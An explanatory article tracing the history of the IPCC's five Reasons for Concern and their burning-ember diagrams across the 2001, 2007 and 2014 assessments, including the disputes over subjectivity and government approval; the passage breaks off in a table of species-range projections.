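# The IPCC's Reasons for Concern and burning-ember diagrams: judging risk by colour instead of probability

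## The five Reasons for Concern and the first burning-ember diagram, 2001

A burning ember is a coloured bar that shows how a climate risk grows as the world warms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, drew the first five in 2001. Each bar is set against a temperature scale, and its colour deepens from white through yellow to red as warming increases; since 2014 the darkest colour has been purple. The five original bars match the five Reasons for Concern (RFCs), the broad categories into which the IPCC groups climate risks. The IPCC has re-assessed these categories in every full report since then and has drawn embers for many narrower risks. The colours have no stated probabilities. IPCC authors read the published research, discuss it, and agree on the temperatures at which one colour should change to the next.

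### The IPCC and its reports

The IPCC was founded in 1988. It regularly assesses the scientific literature on the causes of climate change, its effects on ecosystems and societies, and the possible responses (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, 2025). It does no research of its own. On request, it also advises the governments that have joined the UN climate convention (IPCC, *Synthesis Report*, 2001). Its main products are the Assessment Reports, the first three of which came out in 1990, 1995 and 2001. Three Working Groups each write a volume: Working Group I on the physical climate, II on impacts and adaptation, and III on limiting emissions. The first burning-ember diagram appeared in Working Group II's 2001 volume.

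A team of scientists writes each chapter. They weigh the quality of the published studies on their subject and how far the studies agree, then state their findings and how certain each one is. Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts, and the team has to answer the comments. The 2001 volume of Working Group II had 183 lead authors, 243 contributing authors and 440 reviewers, according to the IPCC's *Footnotes for Summary for Policymakers* (2001). The basic procedure has not changed. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of Working Group I's next volume between 10 August and 2 October 2026, with further rounds to follow.

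Politicians mostly read the Summary for Policymakers rather than the full chapters. Government delegations approve this short version line by line, with the authors in the room. Delegations from 100 countries approved the Working Group II summary in Geneva on 13–16 February 2001. Approval gives the Summary a standing that no journal article has. The IPCC's *Contribution of working group II to the fourth assessment report* (2007) describes its own summary as the organisation's "formally agreed statement" on the subject. Approval also gives governments a say over every sentence and figure, so any diagram in the Summary has been accepted by both scientists and government delegations.

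### What counts as dangerous

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Under Article 2, they aim to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. The article adds that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue sustainably. It does not specify a temperature or concentration, or define "dangerous".

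IPCC authors could not simply supply the missing number. In *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern*, Chapter 19 of the 2001 volume, Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2001) separated how negative the effects of climate change are from how unacceptable they are. Research can help assess how negative the effects are, but whether anyone should accept them is a value judgment, which the authors declined to make. The governments of a low-lying island state and a cold, rich, inland country can agree on every projected impact and still disagree about whether 2 °C is dangerous.

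So the chapter's fourteen lead authors set themselves a narrower job. They would describe how rising temperatures affect different things people care about, and readers would decide where danger begins. Each of the five Reasons for Concern is one way of making that decision.

**RFC1, unique and threatened systems,** covers things that exist only in small areas and are very sensitive to climate. Coral reefs are the standard example, and others include tropical glaciers, mangroves and small island states. Reefs bleach and glaciers retreat at low levels of warming, and a lost reef has no replacement elsewhere.

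**RFC2, extreme weather events,** covers floods, droughts, heatwaves, storms and fires. The harm can increase suddenly. For example, a flood wall holds until the water rises over it, and after that each further centimetre does a great deal of damage.

**RFC3, the distribution of impacts,** is about who is harmed by warming. In 2001 the IPCC expected that a small warming would, on balance, damage the market economies of many developing countries and benefit those of many developed ones. With further warming, those benefits would shrink and then become losses.

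**RFC4, global aggregate impacts,** is the worldwide total of all impacts in a common measure, usually money. The 2001 estimate of the total effect of a small warming on markets was plus or minus a few percent of world economic output.

**RFC5, large-scale singular events,** covers abrupt changes in the climate system, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise sea level by about five metres, or a shutdown of the North Atlantic circulation that carries heat northwards. The authors thought such events unlikely below 2 °C of warming and suspected they might begin at around 4–5 °C.

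The five Reasons for Concern were hard to combine into one number, though policymakers would have found that more convenient. To add up impacts for RFC4, an economist has to let gains in one place cancel losses in another, and has to choose how much a dollar lost by a poor farmer weighs against a dollar gained by a rich one. Smith and colleagues judged that with a small warming the world's total market impact might be slightly positive while most people were worse off. That total would be arithmetically correct, but it would hide the uneven impacts that RFC3 records. Reefs and cultures have no market price, and hardly any economic models of the time counted their loss. For RFC5, the damage could not be multiplied by a probability, because Smith and colleagues saw no way to estimate the chance of certain disruptive events.

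The authors concluded that it did not appear possible, "or perhaps even appropriate", to merge the five reasons for concern into one. They also refused to rank them. The reader therefore sees five bars turning red at different temperatures and must decide which matters most. The authors intended this, because they had left that value judgment to governments.

### How to read an ember

The scale beside each bar shows the rise in global mean temperature above a past baseline, in °C. The colour at any point shows the authors' judgement of the level of risk at that warming. Today's embers use white for undetectable risk, yellow for moderate, red for high and purple for very high. The 2001 diagram had only white, yellow and red, and defined them more loosely.

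The blended colour between two risk levels marks a risk transition. If a bar starts to turn from yellow to red at 1.5 °C and is fully red at 2.5 °C, the authors have judged the risk moderate up to 1.5 °C and high from 2.5 °C upwards, with the change happening somewhere in between. A wide blend may mean that the risk rises slowly or that the authors could not agree on a narrower range, and readers cannot tell which from the diagram. Red means a higher risk than yellow, but the colours do not show how much higher.

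The 2001 diagram shows warming relative to 1990, while later reports use 1850–1900 as the baseline. The world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C between the late 19th century and 1990, so 2 °C on the 2001 diagram corresponds to roughly 2.6 °C in later reports.

In the chapter's own version of the figure the authors also wrote short labels on the shaded parts of each bar:

| Category | Label on the lighter shade | Label on the darker shade |
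|---|---|---|
| RFC1, unique and threatened systems | Risks to some | Risks to many |
| RFC2, extreme weather events | Increase | Large increase |
| RFC3, distribution of impacts | Negative for some regions | Negative for most regions |
| RFC4, global aggregate impacts | Positive or negative market impacts; majority of people adversely affected | Net negative in all metrics |
| RFC5, large-scale singular events | Very low | Higher |

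These labels describe five different things. A darker shade depends on how many systems are at risk for RFC1, how many regions lose for RFC3, and how probable an event is for RFC5, though no numerical probability is given. Two bars of the same colour at 3 °C therefore do not represent equal harm. Colours can be compared safely within one bar, but much less safely between bars.

An ember grades risk, which in the IPCC's current vocabulary has three parts. A hazard is the physical event, such as a river flood of a certain height. Exposure is the people and things in its way, such as the houses on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how easily they come to harm, which depends on whether the houses are sturdy, whether a warning arrives in time and whether the owners can afford to rebuild. The same flood can be a nuisance in one valley and a catastrophe in the next, so a hazard has no risk level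 of its own. The IPCC worked out this scheme only in the 2010s. The 2001 colours reflected exposure and vulnerability only as far as the underlying studies had considered them, and often they had not. Smith and colleagues warned that most studies neglected how growing populations, rising wealth and new technology would change people's vulnerability.

The IPCC also has two vocabularies for certainty, and mixing them up is the most common way to misread its findings. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current rules in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence is a verbal grade, from "very low" to "very high", for how well founded a finding is. Authors base it on the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence agrees (low, medium or high). Likelihood is a probability expressed in words. "Likely"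 means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Under these rules, neither authors nor readers should treat confidence as a probability. High confidence means that a finding rests on good and consistent evidence, not that it has, say, an 80% chance of being true.

The 2001 Summary for Policymakers did not yet separate confidence from probability. Its footnotes define the confidence words as probability ranges: "high" meant 67–95%, "medium" 33–67%, "low" 5–33%. Chapter 19 gave rough probabilities on that scale, with high confidence that many extreme events would become more frequent and more severe even with a small warming, but only low to medium confidence that rapid and large warming would cross thresholds for events such as an ice-sheet collapse. The coloured bars show a severity for each temperature but not the confidence in it, apart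 from what a reader can guess from the blending. The IPCC began to attach confidence levels to the transitions between colours only with the Fifth Assessment Report, in 2014.

### Making the 2001 diagram

Two later accounts describe how the team worked. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) reviews the method's history. Several of these researchers had written for the IPCC, some as far back as 2001. For his doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, the geographer Martin Mahony read archived drafts and review comments and interviewed 13 scientists who had worked on the diagram between 1999 and 2009.

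Smith and colleagues first needed a measure to compare impacts against, and considered emissions, greenhouse gas concentrations, global temperature together with sea level, regional climate, and the intensity of extreme events. Concentrations would have fitted Article 2 best, because the convention aims to stabilise them. But most impact studies started from a given change in climate and stopped at 2100, whereas concentrations would probably not stabilise until later. One concentration can also lead to very different climates. They calculated that carbon dioxide at 550 parts per million could go with anything from 1 to 3 °C of warming above 1990. Regional climate and extreme events are closer to what does the damage, but are much harder to trace back to concentrations. Global mean temperature falls between concentrations and regional climate. The studies could be converted to it, and it could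 be related, with some uncertainty, to greenhouse gases.

Plotting risk against global average temperature leaves out several things, most of which the authors acknowledged. The same 2 °C of global warming can make a region wetter or drier, and that matters more to its farmers than the global average does. Sea level lags far behind temperature, so the temperature in a given year does not show how much rise is already on its way. The diagram also omits the speed of warming. The authors had no doubt that 3 °C in 50 years could be far worse than 3 °C over 100 or 200, because people, crops and forests would have less time to adjust, but both appear as the same point. Most of the research available to them compared one stable climate with another, so they had little evidence for showing the effects of speed. Zommers and colleagues add that the authors had to pool studies in which the world reaches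 the same warming at quite different dates, so they could not show how slower warming lowers the risk by leaving more room to adapt. Mahony and Hulme (2012), in *The Colour of Risk*, report a geographer's objection that a single global axis removes the geography of climate change altogether.

The list of five reasons grew during the writing, though accounts differ slightly on how. According to Zommers and colleagues, early drafts had three "lines of evidence": unique and threatened systems, aggregate impacts, and large-scale singular events. The distribution of impacts and extreme weather were added later. Mahony instead describes large-scale events as an addition that owed much to one author's work on tipping points in the climate system. In the first draft sent to experts, the diagram had one threshold of harm for all the categories. The authors later gave each category its own threshold.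 Otherwise, the figure would have offered the single answer to "what is dangerous?" that they had ruled out.

The team divided warming above 1990 levels into three coarse bands, calling anything up to about 2 °C "small", about 2–3 °C "medium" and more than about 3 °C "large". They used "small" for convenience, noting that a warming of 2 °C over a century would exceed anything human civilisation has experienced. The team concluded that adverse effects begin with a small warming for unique systems, extreme weather and the distribution of impacts, with a medium warming for aggregate impacts, and with a large warming for large-scale singular events.

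The 2001 team got from the studies to the bands, and from the bands to the edges of the colours, by arguing until they agreed. Zommers and colleagues report that the team settled these judgments at its meetings and in response to rounds of review, and that nobody conducted or documented the process systematically. An environmental economist on the team told Mahony that there was no algorithm and no calculation, only the evidence and then "value judgements". An earth system scientist pointed to places on a printed copy of the diagram where the team had "no data points here at all". Readers can check the broad bands against the chapter's text, which gives reasons and examples for each. Anything finer than a band, such as the exact place where a bar begins to redden, rests on conversations of which no record exists. The IPCC's later guidance on uncertainty warns that groups tend to converge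 on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy is for each member to write down a private judgment before the discussion starts, but there is no sign that the 2001 team did so.

The economist's phrase also complicates the chapter's division of labour, in which the authors left value judgments about acceptable risk to governments. The studies do not settle whether bleached reefs in some oceans make a risk "low" or "higher", so someone had to make that value judgment when choosing the colours, before any government saw them.

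The diagram's colours had a forerunner in 1990 and 1991, when a group of researchers presented climate risk as a traffic light that turned from green to amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2 °C. They were proposing targets, and a traffic light suits that purpose because its colours are instructions. The Chapter 19 team tried a scale from green to red but dropped it because green suggested safety, and they did not believe that any further warming was safe. One member also found green less attractive. The team used white at the bottom of the scale instead, though their written definition of white came close to the meaning they had feared readers would see in green.

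The caption in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001), under the version in the Summary for Policymakers, gives these definitions:

- White: neutral, or small negative or positive, impacts or risks.
- Yellow: negative impacts for some systems, or low risks.
- Red: negative impacts or risks that are more widespread, greater in magnitude, or both.

These definitions are loose. Red can mean mild harm in many places or severe harm in a few. Yellow can mean harm that is certain but limited, or harm that is improbable. The caption in the volume's Technical Summary uses different wording, with yellow as "somewhat negative" and red as "more negative". A scientist repeating the exercise with the same studies would have had little guidance on which colours to assign, and IPCC authors did not write a definition for each colour that others could apply until 2014.

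One draft of the diagram used blue to show benefits. Some economic studies had found that the first degree or two of warming would bring the world a net gain, and an economist on the team, whose own work pointed that way, wanted the RFC4 bar to show it. Other studies, including a prominent one by William Nordhaus, found losses from the start. After heated argument the team dropped the blue. The published diagram has no colour for benefit, so possible gains are included in the white or, in RFC4, in a yellow area with a label saying that market impacts might be positive.

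The authors blended the colours deliberately. The same environmental economist called the diagram "skilfully blurred" and explained that the authors had no grounds for declaring 1.9 °C good and 2.1 °C bad, and did not want the figure to work like an on-off switch. In the chapter, they ask readers to take the temperatures as approximate indications of impacts, not as absolute thresholds. Accounts differ on how well the edges reflect what the group agreed. One economist recalled that in the end they made the figure "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on", because everyone was too tired to go on fighting and nobody expected readers to take it seriously. Other interviewees described the transitions as extremely conservative. These are memories from about ten years afterwards, and without minutes of the discussion there is no way to choose between them.

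The chapter's text lists extreme weather fourth, but the diagram puts it second. One of the scientists told Mahony that the team had picked the order that looked best, with the start of the yellow rising diagonally from the second column to the fifth. The current numbering, RFC1 to RFC5, follows the diagram.

Three versions of the diagram came out in 2001. In Chapter 19 the bars are horizontal and run from white through light grey to dark grey, because colour printing was reserved for the summaries. The volume's Technical Summary also has horizontal bars, but in white, yellow and red. The version that became famous is in the Summary for Policymakers, where the bars are vertical, again in colour, and next to a graph of the warming projected to 2100 under different emissions scenarios. A reader could pick a scenario on the left, follow its temperature across, and see which colours it reached.

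Governments had commented on the drafts before that. A reviewer for the United States thought the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and wanted the authors to stop implying that it was good enough to inform policymakers. The German reviewer thought the figure was too reassuring. In black and white, the reviewer wrote, the shading gave the impression that serious effects would begin only at 2–3 °C, although corals were already bleaching and glaciers already shrinking. The authors did not move the shading in response.

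## The Fourth Assessment Report, 2007: revised judgments published without the diagram

In the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, six years after the first diagram, Working Group II reassessed the five Reasons for Concern and found them, on the whole, more serious. It published the new judgments only in words, with no updated diagram in either the chapter on the five concerns or the Summary for Policymakers. A group of authors published their new version of the diagram in a scientific journal in 2009. The dispute behind the omission is better documented than the making of the 2001 diagram, because the IPCC had begun to release reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies.

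Much of the history again comes from Martin Mahony. His *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (2015) follows the diagram from production to reception, and a chapter of his thesis, *Epistemic geographies of climate change* (2013), covers the same case with long extracts from the comments.

### A new team

Zommers and colleagues count nineteen authors of the 2007 chapter, only two of whom had worked on the 2001 chapter. Patwardhan of India, Semenov of Russia and the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider led the team. Governments had approved an outline that asked the team to address Article 2 and to identify "key vulnerabilities", meaning potentially severe effects of climate change that deserve policymakers' particular attention. In the expert volume of the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006), the Working Group's co-chairs reminded the team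 that they had "fought hard and long" to make delegates accept the chapter at all.

Authors told Mahony and Hulme that they were reluctant to adopt the whole 2001 scheme when the research had grown so much. With so many new members, the team was less likely to repeat the old judgments out of habit. But it was not fully independent, because it kept the 2001 categories and had the 2001 figure to look at as it worked.

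### The seven criteria

To decide which vulnerabilities were "key", the authors took seven criteria from the literature. The IPCC (2007) lists them in the final chapter:

- magnitude: how large the impacts are;
- timing: how soon they come, and how fast;
- persistence and reversibility: whether the harm lasts, and whether anything can undo it;
- likelihood of the impacts, and confidence in the estimates;
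- potential for adaptation: how far people or ecosystems could adjust;
- distribution: who bears the harm;
- importance of the system at risk.

The criteria can conflict. Patwardhan, Semenov and colleagues (2006) estimated in the July 2006 draft of the chapter, *Assessing Key Vulnerabilities and the Risk from Climate Change*, that losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would eventually raise the sea by about 12 metres and might be irreversible. Few vulnerabilities rank higher on magnitude and persistence. But the ice would take between several centuries and a few millennia to disappear, which weakens the case on timing and leaves more room to adapt. American reviewers asked whether a vulnerability had to meet one criterion or all of them to count as key. The authors replied that they would note the relevant criteria beside each entry in their summary table. This would let readers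 see the grounds for each choice, but the authors gave no rule for weighing one criterion against another.

The American reviewers also wanted to remove the seventh criterion, because importance "is inherently a value judgment" and people value systems differently. The authors agreed that judging importance was subjective but kept the criterion. Zommers and colleagues report that the authors then applied only the other six, leaving the seventh to policymakers. This followed the division of labour of 2001. A biologist can estimate how much of a reef will bleach and whether it will recover, but biology cannot determine whether the reef matters more than a glacier or farmland.

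The six criteria are less distinct from the seventh than they seem. RFC1 groups together unique and threatened systems, so placing coral reefs there already involves a judgment that unique things deserve special notice. The American reviewers remarked that "importance of the vulnerable system" covered much the same ground as RFC1. In the final chapter, the IPCC similarly conceded that even the choice of which factual criteria to use has a "normative component", meaning that it depends on values.

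### How the figure left the chapter

Zommers and colleagues write that early versions of the report included a placeholder for a burning-ember diagram. By July 2006 the draft reprinted the 2001 diagram in full, and Patwardhan and colleagues updated each concern in the surrounding text. Their confidence that warming of up to 2 °C above 1990 levels would harm many unique systems had risen from medium to high. They had less confidence than the 2001 team in estimates of economic gains from slight warming, and thought the great ice sheets might begin to melt at a lower temperature than previously thought.

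Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on the draft chapter. By Mahony's count, 39% of the comments and 54% of the words came from the United States. In the government volume of the IPCC review (2006), American reviewers wrote that the chapter "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgments" and that the authors should rewrite it thoroughly or delete it. They objected to the embers on more technical grounds, arguing that the five concerns added a second layer that did not fit well with the seven criteria. They said the criteria already covered unique systems, distribution and large-scale changes, while extreme events were not necessarily persistent and irreversible. The authors wrote "Dropped figure" beside this comment.

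Australia's reviewers, by contrast, found the old figure helpful and suggested printing an updated one next to it. The authors replied that they could defend a qualitative discussion, but that the report's overall findings were not yet settled. Neither note makes clear whether the team removed the old figure because it agreed with the American reviewers, because the figure was out of date, or because the team had never much wanted it.

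Later a small group of American authors with earlier links to the diagram decided over dinner to propose a new version. It was too late to put it in the chapter, so they took it to the session where governments would approve the Summary for Policymakers.

### Brussels, April 2007

The approval session lasted four days. Mahony quotes two accounts of it, which agree on the outcome and differ on who was responsible.

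One account of the diagram's omission comes from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which reports on UN environmental talks. Germany, Austria and Spain had asked for the diagram, and the organisers showed it to a smaller group working on a table of impacts. Switzerland called it too vague. Italy supported it as a figure that policymakers already knew. The United States asked for time to consider it and proposed putting it in the Synthesis Report instead. Spain objected that the two documents had different readers. The next day the Working Group agreed to leave the diagram out. The Synthesis Report later updated the five concerns in words too, without the diagram.

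In his 2009 autobiography, Schneider named officials of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents of the diagram, and listed much of Europe, Canada, New Zealand and the small island states as supporters. He wrote that some scientists from other countries also found the orange gradients too subjective. He told a *New York Times* reporter that the four governments had called the diagram "too much of a judgment". He thought this illogical, because the 2001 diagram had also been a judgment, and governments had approved it.

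The *Bulletin* passage does not mention China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, and the one plain criticism it records came from Switzerland. Schneider took part in the session and badly wanted the diagram included, so he may have known more than the reporters but may also have been less fair. Both accounts leave out three things that Mahony and Hulme learned from interviews. The chapter contained no such figure, which gave delegations a procedural argument against adding one to its summary. There was little time to negotiate. Some leaders of Working Group II disliked the framework itself.

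The review comments hint at what the leaders disliked. The co-chairs complained that an early draft was "too obsessed" with Article 2, but they did not object to coloured bars. They asked why the draft had no embers for separate sectors or regions, like those in the chapters on ecosystems and on Australia. Those chapters kept their figures, so the 2007 volume does grade climate risks by colour, for ecosystems along two paths of warming and for several sectors in Australia and New Zealand. It omits only the five global bars, which encourage readers to decide what is dangerous for the whole world.

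Delegates also argued over the word "dangerous". The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete a sentence describing the chapter's work as guidance for identifying dangerous climate change under Article 2 of the climate convention. Russia, Belgium, Austria, the United Kingdom and others opposed them. The delegates settled on British wording about helping decision makers respond to risks, which dropped the reference to the convention. The chapter's wording had softened as well. In the July 2006 draft, a definition of "dangerous" had to "incorporate value judgments" and come from a political process. In the final version, it "involves other judgements informed by the state of scientific knowledge".

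### Interests or ideas of objectivity

Schneider blamed national interest, and described his four opponents as big producers and users of fossil fuels. Some of the American comments fit that reading. Two asked the authors to lower confidence levels, one from medium to low and the other from high to low, in a passage that only reported what the IPCC had concluded in 2001, and the authors refused. Others asked for more attention to the benefits of warming. A reviewer who sincerely thought the evidence was weak might have made most of these requests, but probably not the two that would have changed the findings of a report already published.

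Mahony thinks the interests explain too little, though he does not deny them. He argues that countries differ in what they accept as objective public knowledge. He suggests that officials in the United States trust numbers, try to keep values out of risk assessment, and expect those who want regulation to prove harm first. German environmental policy has put more weight on precaution and on including every viewpoint. This would explain why the same 2001 shading looked speculative to American reviewers and too reassuring to a German one.

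The comments on the 2006 draft partly support his argument, because unease about value judgments went well beyond Schneider's four countries. France wanted to cut a sentence saying that ethical, moral or religious arguments might inform such judgments. Japan asked the authors to remove a specific level for stabilising greenhouse gases. But China praised the statement that science alone could not define "dangerous" and asked the authors to keep it.

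But Mahony's evidence for national cultures is mostly unsigned comments, and the American ones drew on outside experts and stakeholders as well as officials. Later events also count somewhat against him. In 2010 the economist Gary Yohe published a version of the embers for the United States, and John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, showed Obama the paper. The change of administration since Brussels may explain this better than American political culture, which had presumably stayed the same.

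### The diagram in PNAS, 2009

Joel Smith and his co-authors tried the journals *Nature* and *Science* before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published their new diagram in 2009. Smith was the first-named author of both the paper and the 2001 chapter, and most of his co-authors had worked on the 2007 chapter. The paper showed the 2001 bars beside the new ones, in which the red reached down to lower temperatures.

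Reviewers for *Nature* and *Science* had raised much the same complaint as the governments. Scientists involved with the diagram told Mahony that these reviewers criticised its "subjective nature" and asked for each decision to be more clearly supported and traceable. The reviewers were not negotiating a summary, so their objections are harder to attribute to national interest than those made in Brussels.

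The PNAS authors acknowledged that their method left room for subjectivity, but defended the judgments as "vetted by three rounds of IPCC review" and approved by governments in the summaries of both the Working Group II volume and the Synthesis Report. This is a fair claim for the written judgments, because the review was detailed and changed the text. For example, when American reviewers questioned whether the records were long enough to show a worldwide increase in intense tropical cyclones, the chapter team removed the phrase from its executive summary.

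The defence is much weaker for the diagram, which the chapter's reviewers never saw. Drawing it meant turning phrases into positions on a temperature scale, and some of the phrases were unclear. The July 2006 draft gave the warming that might melt much of the West Antarctic ice sheet as "2 to 4-5°C", and reviewers from the European Union and Pakistan asked what that meant. Someone drawing the bar for RFC5 would have had to choose an interpretation. Governments had approved the words but declined the diagram, so their approval did not cover where the colours changed.

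### Judgment in colours and in words

Critics of the embers object to both the choice of categories and the placing of the colours. They are right that other authors could have chosen different categories. Yohe's American version has a sixth bar, for national security, which he compiled with the help of the Department of Defense. When American reviewers objected that the table of key vulnerabilities rested on the authors' "collective judgments", and proposed collecting the entries from other chapters, the chapter's authors answered that they had no space for a complete list and that any summary requires some judgment. That seems correct, since the American proposal would only have moved the choice to the other chapters' authors.

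The report still contained judgments about temperature after the colours were left out. Governments that found a coloured bar too subjective approved sentences based on the same reading of the evidence. One graph in the draft showed the chance of passing the European Union's limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. Australia objected that the limit was partly political. The authors deleted the European label but kept the line as a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", the same temperature measured from 1990. Ordinary verbs can hide judgment as well. A European Union reviewer counted 78 uses of "may", 42 of "could" and 13 of "might" in the draft, and complained that readers could not tell whether the authors' confidence was low or very high.

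Still, drawing a diagram takes more judgment than writing a sentence. An author can write that a risk grows with "up to 2 °C" of warming and add a confidence level and a reason. On a bar, the yellow has to start at a particular temperature even if no study supports it, and in 2001 and 2009 the authors gave no confidence level for that temperature. Readers may then treat it as more precise than the authors intended. In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Schneider himself took the temperature at which each of the 2001 bars turned red as a data point, and calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous warming from about 45% to nearly zero. They called the red zones a "consensus estimate", although the 2001 authors had deliberately blurred the edges.

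The stronger part of the criticism, that outsiders could not check the judgments, applies to the 2007 text as much as to the 2009 diagram. After critics found errors in the 2007 report, which had left out the diagram, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined it at length. The agency's director, Maarten Hajer, wrote that the report's authors had often invoked expert judgment as a "magical formula" to fill gaps in the literature without explaining their reasoning. IPCC authors first answered this criticism with a formal procedure for expert elicitation in 2019.

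## The Fifth Assessment Report, 2014: written definitions for each colour

Working Group II brought the five global embers back in 2014, in Chapter 19 of its volume for the Fifth Assessment Report and in the Summary for Policymakers. The chapter, *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities* (Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues, 2014), added purple as a fourth colour and defined each colour in writing. One of its seven lead authors, Michael Oppenheimer, had worked on both the 2007 chapter and the 2009 paper in PNAS. Five of the seven then joined a larger group to write *IPCC reasons for concern regarding climate change risks* (O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017), which explained the evidence behind every change of colour.

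### The four levels

The chapter defines the colours as follows:

- White (undetectable risk): scientists cannot detect any relevant impact and attribute it to climate change.
- Yellow (moderate risk): they can do both with at least medium confidence, and the size of the risk justifies the grade.
- Red (high risk): impacts would be severe and widespread, and the risk is high on at least one of four criteria for "key risks".
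- Purple (very high risk): the risk is high on all four criteria, which include irreversible or persistent harm and a limited ability to adapt.

Detecting an impact means showing that something has changed, and attributing it means showing that climate change helped cause the change. The colours grade only the additional risk from climate change when the world reaches a given temperature and then stays at or above it. Oppenheimer and colleagues call the risk "low" in the blend between white and yellow and "substantial" in the blend between yellow and red, so the four definitions give six grades in practice.

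In 2001 white covered both small gains and small losses. Since 2014 it has meant that nobody has yet demonstrated an impact. Outsiders can check the boundary between white and yellow more easily than the others, because another chapter of the same volume lists the impacts that scientists have detected and attributed to climate change. For RFC1, unique and threatened systems, the team started the yellow below the average temperature of 1986–2005. They did so because the list included impacts on at least one ecosystem, one physical system and one human system, with at least medium confidence that climate change had played a major role in each.

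The drawback of these definitions is that a bar can stay white because evidence is slow to arrive. By 2014 scientists had attributed shifts in many species' ranges, and earlier flowering and breeding, to warming. They had not attributed any worldwide total of lost species, lives or money to it, so the bar for RFC4 (global aggregate impacts) was still white at recent temperatures. O'Neill and colleagues add that the lack of extinctions attributed to climate change is unsurprising, since a species usually takes decades to die out and faces several pressures.

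The rule also fails for future warming, because nobody can detect impacts that have not happened yet. RFC4 turns fully yellow at about 1.6 °C above the late 19th century, and the authors had to use projections to place that point. For RFC5, large-scale singular events, they accepted early warning signs as evidence, such as mass coral bleaching and changes in Arctic ecosystems that might precede an abrupt shift.

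### The criteria for a key risk

The definitions of red and purple depend on the idea of a key risk, meaning a potentially severe one. The 2014 team reduced the seven criteria of 2007 to four:

- magnitude: how much harm would follow, in deaths, illness, money, cultural loss or unequal burdens;
- probability and timing: how likely the harm is, and how soon it would come;
- irreversibility and persistence: whether the harm, or the conditions that lead to it, would last;
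- limited ability to reduce the risk, whether by cutting emissions or by adapting.

The 2014 chapter, unlike the 2007 one, gives a rule for how many criteria a risk has to meet. A key risk need not meet every criterion, a red risk must be high on at least one, and a purple risk must be high on all of them.

Under the rule for purple, O'Neill and colleagues kept RFC5 out of that colour up to about 5.6 °C, the top of their scale, because the great ice sheets may melt slowly enough for people to adapt.

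The 2007 authors had left the importance of the system at risk to policymakers, but it became part of the assessment again in 2014. Oppenheimer and colleagues used it to decide which vulnerabilities were key, arguing that the choice is less subjective when a community's survival depends on the system. O'Neill and colleagues included it in their definition of magnitude. A reader who cares little about coral reefs, or a great deal about farmland, could therefore apply the same four criteria to the same studies and choose other colours.

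### From 102 key risks to five bars

The bars drew on two pieces of work. The Chapter 19 team read the impact studies and provisionally placed each colour on each bar. Meanwhile, the teams writing the chapters on regions and sectors used the four criteria to identify the key risks in their own fields. Zommers and colleagues count 102 of these risks. Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and responding to danger from climate change*, count 142 in the whole volume, including many for individual cities.

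O'Neill and colleagues give some of the reasons for the chapter teams' choices. Loss of rural livelihoods seemed a broader concern than loss of urban ones, because people were already leaving the countryside in large numbers and climate change would add to the pressure. Heat deaths were already widespread, and more extreme heat was virtually certain by 2100. The link between climate and insect-borne diseases was less direct and harder to quantify.

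The Chapter 19 team then grouped the key risks into eight and matched each group to the Reasons for Concern it bore on:

| Overarching key risk | Reasons for Concern |
|---|---|
| Death, injury and lost livelihoods on low-lying coasts and small islands | RFC1 to RFC5 |
| Ill-health and lost livelihoods in cities from inland flooding | RFC2, RFC3 |
| Breakdown of power, water, health and emergency services in extreme weather | RFC2, RFC3, RFC4 |
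| Death and illness from extreme heat | RFC2, RFC3 |
| Food insecurity and breakdown of food systems | RFC2, RFC3, RFC4 |
| Loss of rural income from shortage of water and lower farm output | RFC2, RFC3 |
| Loss of marine and coastal ecosystems | RFC1, RFC2, RFC4 |
| Loss of land and freshwater ecosystems | RFC1, RFC3, RFC4 |

Extreme heat belongs to RFC2 because it is an extreme event and to RFC3 because it harms some people and places far more than others. Finally, the team compared its provisional placements with the eight groups, then confirmed or revised them by consensus. O'Neill and colleagues describe no votes or private estimates at this stage. The IPCC introduced a three-round judgment procedure only in 2019.

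Readers could now see why a risk was on the list, which had been impossible in 2001. Oppenheimer and colleagues concede that other authors might have named other risks. The groups also had less influence on the final colours than the table suggests, because studies linked few of the 102 risks to a particular level of warming. O'Neill and colleagues write that each placement "comes down to an assessment of risk of only some of the impacts". RFC3, the distribution of impacts, draws on seven of the eight groups, but its colours depend mostly on crop yields and water supply. Evidence about coral reefs helped place colours for RFC1, RFC2 and RFC5, so three of the five bars would need to be reassessed if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

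### One transition in full: red for global aggregate impacts

RFC4 turns red at about 3.6 °C. The team considered two kinds of worldwide harm, to biodiversity and to the economy, and had far more evidence on the first. O'Neill and colleagues cite projections for tens of thousands of species, which get much worse between 2 °C, where the bar is yellow, and 3–3.6 °C:

| Projection | At about 2 °C | At higher warming |
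|---|---|---|
| Widespread plants losing over half their range | 23% (±4) | 57% (±6) at 3.6 °C |
| Widespread animals losing over half their range | 13% (±3) | 34% (±7) at 3.6 °C |
| Birds at increased risk of extinction | 24–50% | 26–62% at 2.9–3.4 °C |
| Amphibians at increased risk of extinction | 22–44% | 30–58% at 2.9–3.4 °C |
| Corals at increased risk of extinction | 15–32% | 42–65% at 2.9–3.4 °C |

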